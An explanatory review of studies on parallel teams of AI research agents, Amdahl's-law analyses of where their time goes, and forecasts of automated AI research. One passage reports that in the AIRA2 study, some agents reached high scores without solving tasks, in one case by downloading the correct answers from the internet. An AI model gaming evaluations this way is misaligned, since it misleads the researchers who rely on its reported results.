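The last improvements in SkyPilot's run are also uncertain. Three of the 16 processors were H200s, which complete about 9% more updates in five minutes than the other 13, all H100s. The agent noticed that the same program scored about 0.005 better on an H200. It began to screen ideas on the H100s and retest the best two or three on the H200s, which showed that some settings improved the score on one chip but worsened it on the other. The 0.005 difference between chips is larger than the improvement from 0.977 to 0.974, so some of that improvement may have come from the faster chips.

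### Teams that share their results

Gao and colleagues compared the single agent with AutoScientists, a team of nine agents. Three analyse results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. All nine share the best program so far, a log of every result, and a list of dead ends, and they criticise proposals before running them. When progress stalls, they can regroup around different ideas. If a gain is small enough to be due to chance, the team adopts the change only after a second run confirms it.

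| Starting program | Starting error | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's original | 0.998 | 0.9790 after 50 experiments | 0.9777 after 50 experiments |
| The team's best from those 50 experiments | 0.9777 | No improvement in 100 experiments | 0.9730 after 93 experiments |

Starting from the original program, the team reached an error of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent took 65. This difference could be due to chance, because repeated runs of the same program differ by about 0.0007 in error, and two more runs of the team ended at 0.9795 and 0.9780 after more than 60 experiments each.

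The difference was clearer when the team and the single agent both started from the team's best program. The team accepted seven improvements and the single agent none, although both had the same list of dead ends. One of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program, but the total gain of 0.0047 was nearly seven times the usual variation between runs. The team's first discovery was to change the order of steps in the attention calculation. The single agent never proposed this and kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

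This comparison counts experiments rather than hours, so the team's advantage came from a wider range of ideas, not from working faster. The team also used more language-model computing than the single agent. Starting from the original program, the single agent had reached 0.9773 on its own, about as good as the team's program. The result therefore shows only that the single agent got stuck on a program that another system had already tuned. Each side made only one attempt.

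Agents working in parallel lose much of their advantage if they can't see one another's results. Gao and colleagues also let six agents work separately, with 50 experiments in total. Five found the same first improvement, a smaller training batch, within two experiments each. They then followed different paths and, without shared records, could not combine their discoveries. The best agent reached only 0.9833.

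To measure the effect on wall-clock time, Gao and colleagues gave the team of agents one, two and four processors. The average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.4 and then 4.4, so four processors gave a speedup of 2.18. The speedup was less than fourfold because training takes only about five of the 9.7 minutes. The agents spend much of the rest reasoning or reading and writing files, which extra processors don't speed up.

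By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 2.18 on four processors means that 28% of the time, or 2.7 minutes per experiment, is serial, so adding processors could never make the search more than 3.6 times faster. This limit applies mainly to very short experiments. If each model trained for five hours and the serial part still took 2.7 minutes, four processors would give a speedup of about 3.9. The team could also reduce the serial part by working asynchronously.

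### Time spent waiting and time spent reasoning

When experiments take longer, agents spend most of their time waiting. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight processors, to improve a four-billion-parameter language model that had completed only its first stage of training. In 104 hours, the agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

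The agents spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning. Reasoning and running commands together took about 9% of the session, and waiting for jobs took 87%. A typical agent turn took four seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours. The table uses Amdahl's law to show what would happen if one of these activities took no time and everything else stayed the same.

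| Activity that takes no time | Share of session time | Speedup | Length of the 104-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3.6% | 1.04 | 100 hours |
| Reasoning and running commands | 9% | 1.10 | 95 hours |
| Waiting for jobs | 87% | 7.7 | 14 hours |

Infinitely fast thinking would therefore save less than four hours. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the agents often had several jobs running while they reasoned, which kept much of their thinking off the critical path. GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of the available GPU-hours. If the agents ran the same experiments, faster thinking would probably save about an hour at most.

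More processors would have helped more, since the existing ones were busy 93% of the time. But the winning model was made by training on worked examples, then reinforcement learning, then averaging several models, then training on the best of the model's own answers, and each step needed the model from the step before. The first step alone took each agent between 4.4 and 8.5 hours.

Some steps also had to wait for an earlier result. Ten hours into the project, one agent found that many of its model's answers got stuck repeating the same text. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because it trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. The agent then produced a quarter of the training answers by always choosing the most likely next token, as most of the tests did. By hour 15, loops on a small set of validation problems had fallen from 86 to 18, and the model's score later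 rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other three agents adopted the method within six hours of its first use. The agents could not have found this fault at the start, even with more processors, because no trained model existed yet.

The agents combined their parallel work by averaging the parameters of their models. In one experiment, averaging two equally good models from different agents raised the score by two to three points, and from hour 21 every new best model included training by several agents. But within the first hour all four agents had chosen the same public dataset as their main source, and they tested few alternatives. The best score reached 60 within a day and rose by only about seven points over the next three days. Four copies of the same AI model tend to have similar ideas, so they explore fewer options than four different researchers might.

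### Ten weeks of single experiments

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent designed an unusual image-recognition network over ten weeks, running one experiment at a time. It submitted about 150 jobs, about 130 of which ran for at least five minutes. The median run took about 2.5 hours. If all 130 had taken that long, training would have filled only 325 of the 1,680 hours in ten weeks.

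Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that training and waiting in the queue for a shared computer cluster took up about 90% of the time, but they don't separate the two. The runs used about 2,400 GPU-hours on at most two GPUs each, so training must have taken at least roughly 1,200 hours, or 71% of the ten weeks. That leaves at most about 310 hours of the 90% for the queue, or two hours per job. Most of the training time came from a few long runs, one of which lasted six days, so a typical short experiment could have spent almost as long in the queue as in training.

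The agent's activity accounts for the other 10%, about 170 hours. This is more than an hour per job, although the agent usually needed only a few minutes to edit the program and read the results. Interruptions probably explain part of the difference, since the agent sometimes reached its usage limit for the language model or needed a person to get it working again. Removing all this time would shorten the project from ten weeks to nine.

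The researchers ran one experiment at a time because they thought parallel runs would make it harder to see what each change did. But experiments that each test one change can run in parallel, as they did in the development of SmolLM3. After its 30th idea succeeded, the agent tested 12 more changes to the same network, one after another, and all 12 failed. If it had proposed them together and had 12 processors, it could have tested them all in the time of the longest run.

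### Choosing better experiments

If researchers spend most of their time waiting for results, they can save more time by choosing better experiments than by thinking faster. Gao and colleagues tested a version of AutoScientists without its three analysts, in which the agents that ran the experiments also chose them. The lowest error after 50 experiments was 0.9817, compared with 0.9777 with the analysts. They ran this version only once, but the difference is more than five times the usual variation between runs of the same program.

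If a project divides its time as Athanor did, and better choices halve the number of experiments it has to wait for, waiting falls from 87% of the original time to about 44%. The whole project then takes a little over half as long, whereas making reasoning instantaneous would have saved less than 4% of the time.

The saving depends on which experiments a better researcher leaves out. If they would have run alongside others, the critical path stays the same.

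Extra reasoning takes little time by comparison. Doubling the reasoning time in Athanor would have lengthened the project by at most 3.6%, and removing about one in 24 of the hours spent waiting would have made up for that. The extra reasoning would also have added little to the project's $11,800 cost, since the language model accounted for only 9% of it.

Agents can also save time by using what they learned on earlier tasks. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents series of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. They compared agents that kept their files and history from one problem to the next with copies that started each problem afresh. After a quarter of the time, the experienced agents led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points,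 and only two of the five agents were still ahead of their copies.

An agent scored zero until it had a working solution, so part of the early lead came from submitting one sooner. Experience therefore helped the agents find good solutions faster but did not reliably lead to better ones. A laboratory that stops as soon as it reaches a target would benefit from this head start, while one that always uses all its time would gain very little.

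## More agents or more time: controlled comparisons

The experiments with Karpathy's autoresearch loop gave only a rough idea of how much time extra machines save. More systematic recent studies give the same AI model the same tasks and vary the number of agents, the time available and whether the agents can see one another's results.

### Workers and hours in AIRA2

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (*AIRA2*, 2026) tested a research agent on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The system keeps a collection of candidate programs and improves them using several workers, which are AI agents that each have their own graphics processor. Workers never wait for each other. Whenever one becomes free, the system gives it an existing program to improve or, in 15% of cases, two to combine. The system strongly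 favors better programs but sometimes picks weaker ones. With ten programs in the collection, it picks the best one 45% of the time and the second best 27%.

The table gives the average percentile rank, where 100 means first place among the human competitors and 0 means last. Each figure is an average over three runs on each competition.

| Workers | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
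| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight workers running for three hours scored 59.9, compared with 56.8 for one worker running for a day. Both used 24 GPU-hours, so the eight workers finished in an eighth of the time with no loss of quality. The 3.1-point difference could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of nearly four points. But the gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours, which is 18 hours for eight workers and six days for one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a single worker tends to get stuck near an early solution, while eight can try several changes to the same program at once.

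Most of the benefit came from the first few workers. Going from four to eight workers added three points after three hours but made no measurable difference after 24 or 72 hours.

In the last row of the table, eight workers wrote programs from scratch and the system kept the best. With eight times as many machines, they reached about the same score in 24 hours as one ordinary worker did in 72, but then hardly improved. In this version, workers also couldn't use their own earlier attempts, so the comparison measures the value of building on earlier results, whether their own or other workers'. To measure the value of sharing alone, the team would have had to run eight separate copies of the one-worker system and keep the best result.

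A better model saved as much time as the extra machines. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Gemini 3.0 Pro, eight workers scored 71.7 after three hours, almost exactly what the older model had scored after 24 hours. Some of these gains may come from memory, because many winning Kaggle solutions are public and a longer search gives a model more chances to recall one.

### Extrapolating the AIRA2 results

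Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for one, two, four and eight workers. If N is the number of workers and t the time in hours, the percentile rank is

P = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1).

The formula matches the reported scores if the logarithms are to base 10. For eight workers and three hours, g is 0.973 × 0.949 × 1.600 = 1.48, which gives a rank of 59.6, close to the measured 59.9.

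For a fixed budget of C worker-hours, the formula gives the highest score with about √(0.54C) workers, so a laboratory with four times the budget should use twice as many workers for twice as long. Eight workers running for 72 hours use 576 worker-hours. The formula's best split of that budget is 18 workers for 32 hours, which would give about the same score in less than half the time.

Matching in three hours what eight workers achieve in 72 hours would take about 1,400 workers, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested range. The product of the two logarithms must stay at 2.28 × 1.60 = 3.65. At three hours the first logarithm is only 0.949, so the second must rise to 3.84. The laboratory would finish 24 times sooner but use 7.5 times as many worker-hours.

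Even the estimate of 1,400 workers may be optimistic, because it assumes that adding workers keeps raising the score. The formula predicts that going from four workers to eight raises the 72-hour score by 3.6 points, but the measured score fell by half a point. With standard errors of 3.4 points, the data can't rule out either a real gain or no gain.

The formula also can't be used to find a minimum time, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form in which enough workers can make up for any shortage of time. By the same calculation, about 670,000 workers would reach the 72-hour score in one hour, and about 2 × 10^35 would reach it in six minutes. But if a winning model takes two hours to train, it can't be submitted after six minutes, however many workers there are. Researchers could look for this limit by fixing a short deadline and adding workers until the score stops rising.

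### Why sharing results saves time

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, use a simple model to explain the value of sharing. A task requires m improvements, one after another, and agent i needs a time X_ij to find improvement j. If k agents work separately, the task is finished when the fastest of them has found all m improvements. If they share each improvement as soon as one of them finds it, they all move on together. The two completion times are

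separate: min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

shared: (min over i of X_i1) + (min over i of X_i2) + … + (min over i of X_im).

The shared time is never longer, because a different agent can be the fastest at each step. The table gives average times for an invented task with ten improvements, each of which takes one agent an hour on average. In the two middle columns, the search times follow an exponential distribution, as in Park and colleagues' worked example. The last column also assumes, unlike their model, that each improvement takes at least 15 minutes, perhaps because an experiment takes that long to run.

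| Agents | Separate, hours | Shared, hours | Shared, at least 15 minutes per improvement, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Because of the minimum, even an unlimited team needs two and a half hours, the length of the critical path. Doubling the number of agents would always halve the time if there were no minimum.

The benefit also shrinks if agents copy one another's ideas as well as their results. If five agents split into two groups, and the agents in each group all try the same things, the team progresses only as fast as two agents. In the column without a minimum, the task would then take five hours instead of two.

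Park and colleagues tested information sharing between agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small computer games. Players have to work out the rules for themselves, and what they learn on one level helps on the next. The agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared files and a log of their findings. A team of three solved 4.6% of the games on average, about as many as 13 agents working separately, and a team of five solved 8.0%, about as many as 33. The gains in solved games came from only four of the 25, because most were too hard for this model, alone or in a team. Newer models solve the games easily, so they would have less to gain from a team.

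On two of the games where sharing had helped, Park and colleagues tested whether extra time could replace extra agents by giving a single agent five times the usual number of moves, the same total as a team of five. On one game, the team solved all levels in 65% of attempts, while the single agent never passed any of the later levels in more than 10% of attempts. On the other, the team succeeded in 15% of attempts and the single agent in none. But when five agents had to divide one agent's usual moves among them, they did worse than that agent alone, because each needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing.

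More time was also a poor substitute for sharing on a packing problem, in which agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the average fraction of the rectangle's area that the pieces fill.

| Plan, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent-hours, at most | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 separate agents, 3 hours | 180 | 0.883 |
| 20 teams of three, 3 hours | 180 | 0.945 |
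| 12 separate agents, up to 72 hours | 864 | 0.891 |
| 2 teams of four, up to 72 hours | 576 | 0.910 |

In the best run, one agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its own version was too slow to help. A second agent read the description and wrote a much faster version, and a third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. Each score in the table comes from the single best run of its kind, so the table is weak evidence of how typical runs score. The long team runs probably scored lower than the short ones because there were only two long runs.

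Of these tasks, the one closest to ordinary machine learning research was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours. The best program from an agent working separately was 3,160 bytes, but the four working together reached 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best known human solution of 2,461. The team was behind for the first hour. Then one agent found a compact design that used the same filters nine times, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it and begun to improve different parts of it. One of the last steps combined the current best program with a slightly larger one that another agent had kept developing. The team would have missed this step if it had dropped every losing version.

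### Ten teams of ten

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that it is usually better to split 100 agents into ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result than to put them all in one team. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on 12 tasks that ranged from writing fast GPU programs to completing formal proofs. The agents worked for 12 hours on 11 of the tasks and for six hours on the other. Members of a team could post notes in a shared forum but had no assigned roles.

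The table shows five of the 12 tasks.

| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof, % of gaps | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying the nodes of a network, points | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Speeding up an attention layer, runs per millisecond | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution, points | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
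| Speeding up text generation, tokens per millisecond | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

With 100 agents in total, the teams of ten did better than separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

Their explanation uses the best-of-N formula. If teams of k agents have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, the expected best score from B agents is

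μ + σ·a(B/k),

where a(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. On the network task, separate agents average about 52 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 should therefore score 52 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.6, and the measured value is 81.5. Teams of ten average 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score 79 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1, compared with a measured 95.1. Cutting the number of attempts from 100 to ten costs little, because the expected maximum grows so slowly, while the higher average counts in full. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it gains nothing from luck.

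On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win. It did worst on tasks where scores were far from normally distributed, for example because many runs failed completely.

On all four tasks, teams of 100 agents did worse than teams of 64, which weakens the case for a single large team. Wang and colleagues think that large teams settle on one solution too early. In one of the smaller teams, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying spreads good ideas quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for alternatives. However, the evidence on teams of 100 is limited to one or two runs per task. The forum also worked less well for very large teams, because its index listed only the newest and unread posts. The best team size varies by task, since both teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100 on the network task.

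Wang and colleagues also compared more agents with more time on the network task. A team of two working for six hours scored 57.4 on average, while one agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7. But the better of two separate agents scored 57.6 after six hours, so the advantage came from having a second attempt, not from sharing. A single agent gained only 0.7 points from the extra six hours, having reached 52.0 halfway through. The six-hour scores come from the first half of 12-hour runs, and agents with a six-hour deadline might have paced themselves differently.

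When a manager agent assigned the work and collected the reports, teams of ten did worse than ordinary teams and even worse than ten separate agents on all three tasks in the comparison. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for ordinary teams. Workers had to wait for the manager, which put its decisions on the critical path. The workers also could not read one another's findings, so the test doesn't show how a manager would do in a team with a forum. AIRA2 also assigns work centrally, but it picks programs with a simple random rule that takes almost no time.

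### A thousand agents on one program

The agents in these teams were mostly improving a single solution. A large team has more to do when the work has many parts that agents can build separately. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) asked teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents to rebuild five large programs in six hours. The agents could run the original program but not see its code. They worked without a manager, and each agent announced which part it would work on, compared its version with the original and merged it into a shared codebase.

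| Agents | Hidden tests passed, average of five programs, % | Hidden tests passed, pandoc only, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 33.9 |
| 8 | 20.7 | not given |
| 32 | 26.5 | not given |
| 128 | 28.8 | 50.9 |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.1 |

Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents on only one program, Pandoc, which converts documents between dozens of formats. Many of the improvements can be made independently, because one agent can work on one format while others work on the rest.

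Larger teams also reached the same pass rate sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and eight agents after an hour and a half. A single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. Going from eight agents to 32 therefore cut the time by a third, and going from 32 to 128 halved it.

Zhan and colleagues added one agent every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that, to keep the agents from claiming the same work. When the team of 128 passed 30%, only about 60 of its agents had started. The team of 1,024 took an hour and three-quarters to reach full size. It used about 4,800 agent-hours, nearly seven times the roughly 700 used by the team of 128, and scored 4.1 percentage points higher.

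It is hard to tell from the scores alone what limited these teams. Some parts of a program depend on others, and all changes have to fit into the same codebase. In the larger teams, some agents specialised in merging other agents' work, which suggests that merging had become a bottleneck. Zhan and colleagues report one score for each team size, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### When dividing the work makes it worse

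Teams can also do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It gave each team about the same total computing as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

| Task | One agent's success rate, % | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% to +81% |
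| Research on the web | 31.8 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, requires looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall, in that order. A typical team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, since the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

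Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in held-out results, and some teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The study also used language models from 2025 and teams of at most about four agents. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated eight of their tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams were clearly ahead on only two or three of the eight, and on several others separate agents scored about the same.

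The different budgets explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies. In the experiments on AIRA2, parallel teams and Agensh, each extra agent added computing. Kim and colleagues kept the total budget fixed, and so did Park and colleagues in the test where five agents had to share the number of moves allowed to one agent and did worse. Splitting a small budget is usually a bad idea if the steps depend on one another. But a laboratory with idle machines can add an agent without taking computing from the others. Kim and colleagues also measured success rather than speed, so a team that scored slightly worse may still have finished sooner.

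### Why the agents need a reliable score

Sharing helps only if the agents can tell which results are worth sharing. In the packing and digit-recognition tasks, they could score any program during the run. Park and colleagues also tried 89 command-line tasks where the official grade came only at the end. A single agent solved 52.5% of them. With two separate attempts, at least one succeeded on 62.4%, while two agents working together succeeded on 60.7%. The last two figures are close, but sharing clearly brought no large benefit. Without a score along the way, a team can't divide a task into confirmed steps, and if two agents agree on the same wrong answer, they lose the benefit of a second attempt.

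Some of the teams that Kim and colleagues tested had a stronger form of the same problem. Best-of-N works only if there is a way to identify the best answer, but in these teams the system joined the agents' separate answers together without comparing or checking them. This helps explain why this kind of team had the worst result on Minecraft.

AIRA2 shows how much unreliable scoring can hurt performance. The system normally sets aside 10% of the labelled data to score every program during the search and another 10% to choose the final one. The agents see the scores but never the correct answers. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let the agents measure their own progress instead, eight workers scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. One worker with reliable scoring reached 56.8 in 24 hours, using a twenty-fourth of the computing that the eight workers used in 72 hours.

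One cause is that agents often made mistakes in their own tests. In one competition, an agent compared text labels with numbers, and its program reported an error of zero whatever the model predicted. A search that uses such a score will keep building on that program, and sharing the result would mislead every other worker too.

Agents can also get a high score without solving the problem. On another set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code and found problems in five of the 11. In the worst case, the agent had downloaded the correct answers from the internet.

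In machine learning research, a reliable score can take a long time to produce. A laboratory can test a Kaggle entry quickly once it has trained the model, but testing a design meant for a large model may require a large training run. That run sets a minimum time for each improvement, as the 15-minute experiment did in the invented task. A test on a small model takes less compute and time, but if it gives a high score to a design that fails at full size, all the agents that share the result will make the same mistake.

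## What forecasts of automated AI research assume about parallel work

The experiments with teams of agents lasted hours or days, and most used no more than 100 agents. To estimate how fast research would go if AI systems did all of it, forecasters have to consider hundreds of thousands of AI researchers working for months. Nobody has tested that, so forecasters usually rely on a formula for the contribution of additional researchers.

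### The parallelization penalty

Many forecasts build on a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of technology and N the number of researchers, then

growth rate of A = α · N^λ / A^β.

Here α is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and the exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Forecasters usually assume a lower value, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. This reduction is called the parallelization penalty. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for technology as a whole.

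| λ | Speedup from 50 times as many researchers | Increase in researchers for a tenfold speedup | Increase in researchers for a thousandfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 316 times | 32 million times |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 27 times | 19,000 times |

Past growth is weak evidence about which row is right. If the number of researchers has grown at a steady rate n and technology at a steady rate g, then N^λ/A^β has stayed constant. That requires λn = βg, so the data determine only the ratio λ/β = g/n. Suppose the number of researchers has grown by 20% a year and the efficiency of algorithms by 30%, so the ratio is 1.5. Values of 0.4 and 0.27 for λ and β fit this history as well as 0.7 and 0.47, but they imply very different speedups from a sudden 50-fold increase in researchers.

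In this model, the ratio λ/β also determines whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research. Better algorithms then let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so N rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β), which increases as A rises if λ/β is above 1. This feedback loop is often called an intelligence explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same condition, but warns that the model is too optimistic because it leaves out the computing that experiments need. The model also leaves out growth in the supply of chips, an omission with the opposite effect.

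If λ is fixed, adding enough researchers can speed up progress by any amount. Even with a λ of 0.4, about seven billion times as many researchers would make a year of progress in an hour, although a single experiment might take a day. The formula fitted to the AIRA2 results has the same flaw.

The predicted speedup can depend heavily on the choice of formula. Under Amdahl's law, if 19% of the work is strictly serial, 50 times as many researchers give a speedup of 4.8, the same as under the power law with λ = 0.4. With 5,000 times as many, the speedup is 30 under the power law and 5.3 under Amdahl's law. Data from small teams might fit both formulas equally well.

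*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions one alternative to a fixed exponent λ, in which a growing population of researchers could do the most parallelizable tasks first, so that each further increase in their number helps less. But fixed exponents remain common. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same λ to any number of automated researchers, even though progress in its model eventually slows unless that number grows.

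### Three imaginary companies

The post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three companies that have different amounts of labour and time but use the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
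| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp for the same company after AI has taken over its research. The 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people.

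Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that gaining time and labour on a similar scale should speed up progress about as much as losing them slows it. AutomatedCorp should therefore make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

They allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse as a company grows. NormalCorp has five times as many workers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. They treat these two increases as roughly equal in effect, which amounts to using exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. Multiplying 3.2 by the 50-fold gain in speed gives about 160 times as much effective labour, before counting quality. A guess of 20 therefore assumes that something other than labour, such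 as computing, holds the company back a good deal.

The table seems to give AutomatedCorp an advantage in serial computing that no real company would have. With 50 years available, it could spend five of them on one training run with 50,000 processors. In reality only a tenth of a year would pass, so the same run would need 2.5 million processors and would have to split well among them. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore both this advantage and SlowCorp's trouble fitting long computations into a week.

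This instruction removes much of the critical path from the comparison. A month-long experiment still takes a month when researchers think 50 times faster, though the wait would feel to them like more than four years. If nothing else changed, this faster thinking would speed up research 20-fold only if waiting for experiments made up no more than 3% of the critical path. In the Athanor project, the agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs, so making everything else 50 times faster would speed up the project by only 15%.

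AutomatedCorp's researchers are also better and more numerous, so they could reduce the waiting by choosing more informative experiments, finding smaller ones that answer the same question, or running several possible follow-ups at once. But for a project like Athanor to go 20 times faster, they would have to cut the waiting about 18-fold. Athanor is only one project, and some of its waiting came from a shortage of processors, so the calculation mainly shows how much the guess depends on better experiments.

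Some readers found the instruction hard to follow. One commenter admitted still expecting SlowCorp to do badly mainly because of serial computing. Another pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 processors per researcher and too little time for an ordinary pretraining run. A company that had always worked under these limits would have developed more parallel training and more automated tuning, and the commenter could not guess how fast it would be. If SlowCorp seems hopeless mainly because its methods don't suit its situation, that is poor evidence that AutomatedCorp would do well.

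Today's companies might be near a point of diminishing returns, and Greenblatt and Lifland answer this worry with another thought experiment. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and are considering the same three companies. To the aliens, the step up to AutomatedCorp would look much as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp looks to people. Unless people have a reason to think that returns to faster work diminish right at human speed, they should expect similar gains from both steps. Data on how laboratories spend their time could provide such a reason.

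### Objections to the comparison

One commenter expected a speedup closer to 10 than 20, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and because managing the groups and combining their results would get harder as their number grew. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's case does not depend on the number of researchers. Even with λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers has about the same effect as making each one five times faster, and the AI researchers are already 50 times faster. This answers the worry about duplication well, but it makes the forecast depend almost entirely on serial speed, which helps least when researchers are waiting for experiments.

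Greenblatt and Lifland note that the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and conclude that research does not need a narrow balance between labour and computing. A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that the largest training runs grew as well. The number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest current runs, may therefore have hardly changed. If only these experiments are informative, a laboratory with far more researchers would soon run out of useful work for them.

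Greenblatt replied with low confidence that small experiments probably do teach researchers something about larger models. A company could also aim for a smaller final model. For example, 10 million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can perform about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, enough for 13 runs of 10^28 FLOP or 13,000 runs of 10^25. Greenblatt estimated that the company would give up a little more than four years of algorithmic progress by choosing the smaller size. That trade might be worthwhile if research then went much faster.

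The commenter agreed that this could work, but doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models or taught models to use tools by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports this doubt. It reviews past work and finds that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computing to develop and confirm. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements of the transformer's growing advantage also support the doubt. Smaller improvements may still be easy to find at small scale, so the objection is strongest for research that aims at a new kind of model.

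Another commenter suggested drawing the dependency graph. People who picture a deep, narrow graph will expect little speedup from faster or more numerous workers, while those who picture a wide graph with many ways around each slow step will expect a large one. Someone replied that such toy models would add little to the evidence from how parallel AI research is now and from the exponents that economists usually find.

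Applying the bounds for greedy schedules to a hypothetical programme with 10,000 weeks of work suggests that the graph adds something.

| Critical path | Time with 100 researchers | Time with 5,000 researchers | Speedup | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 100 to 150 weeks | 50 to 52 weeks | 1.9 to 3 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| 5 weeks | 100 to 105 weeks | 5 to 7 weeks | 14 to 21 | 0.68 to 0.78 |

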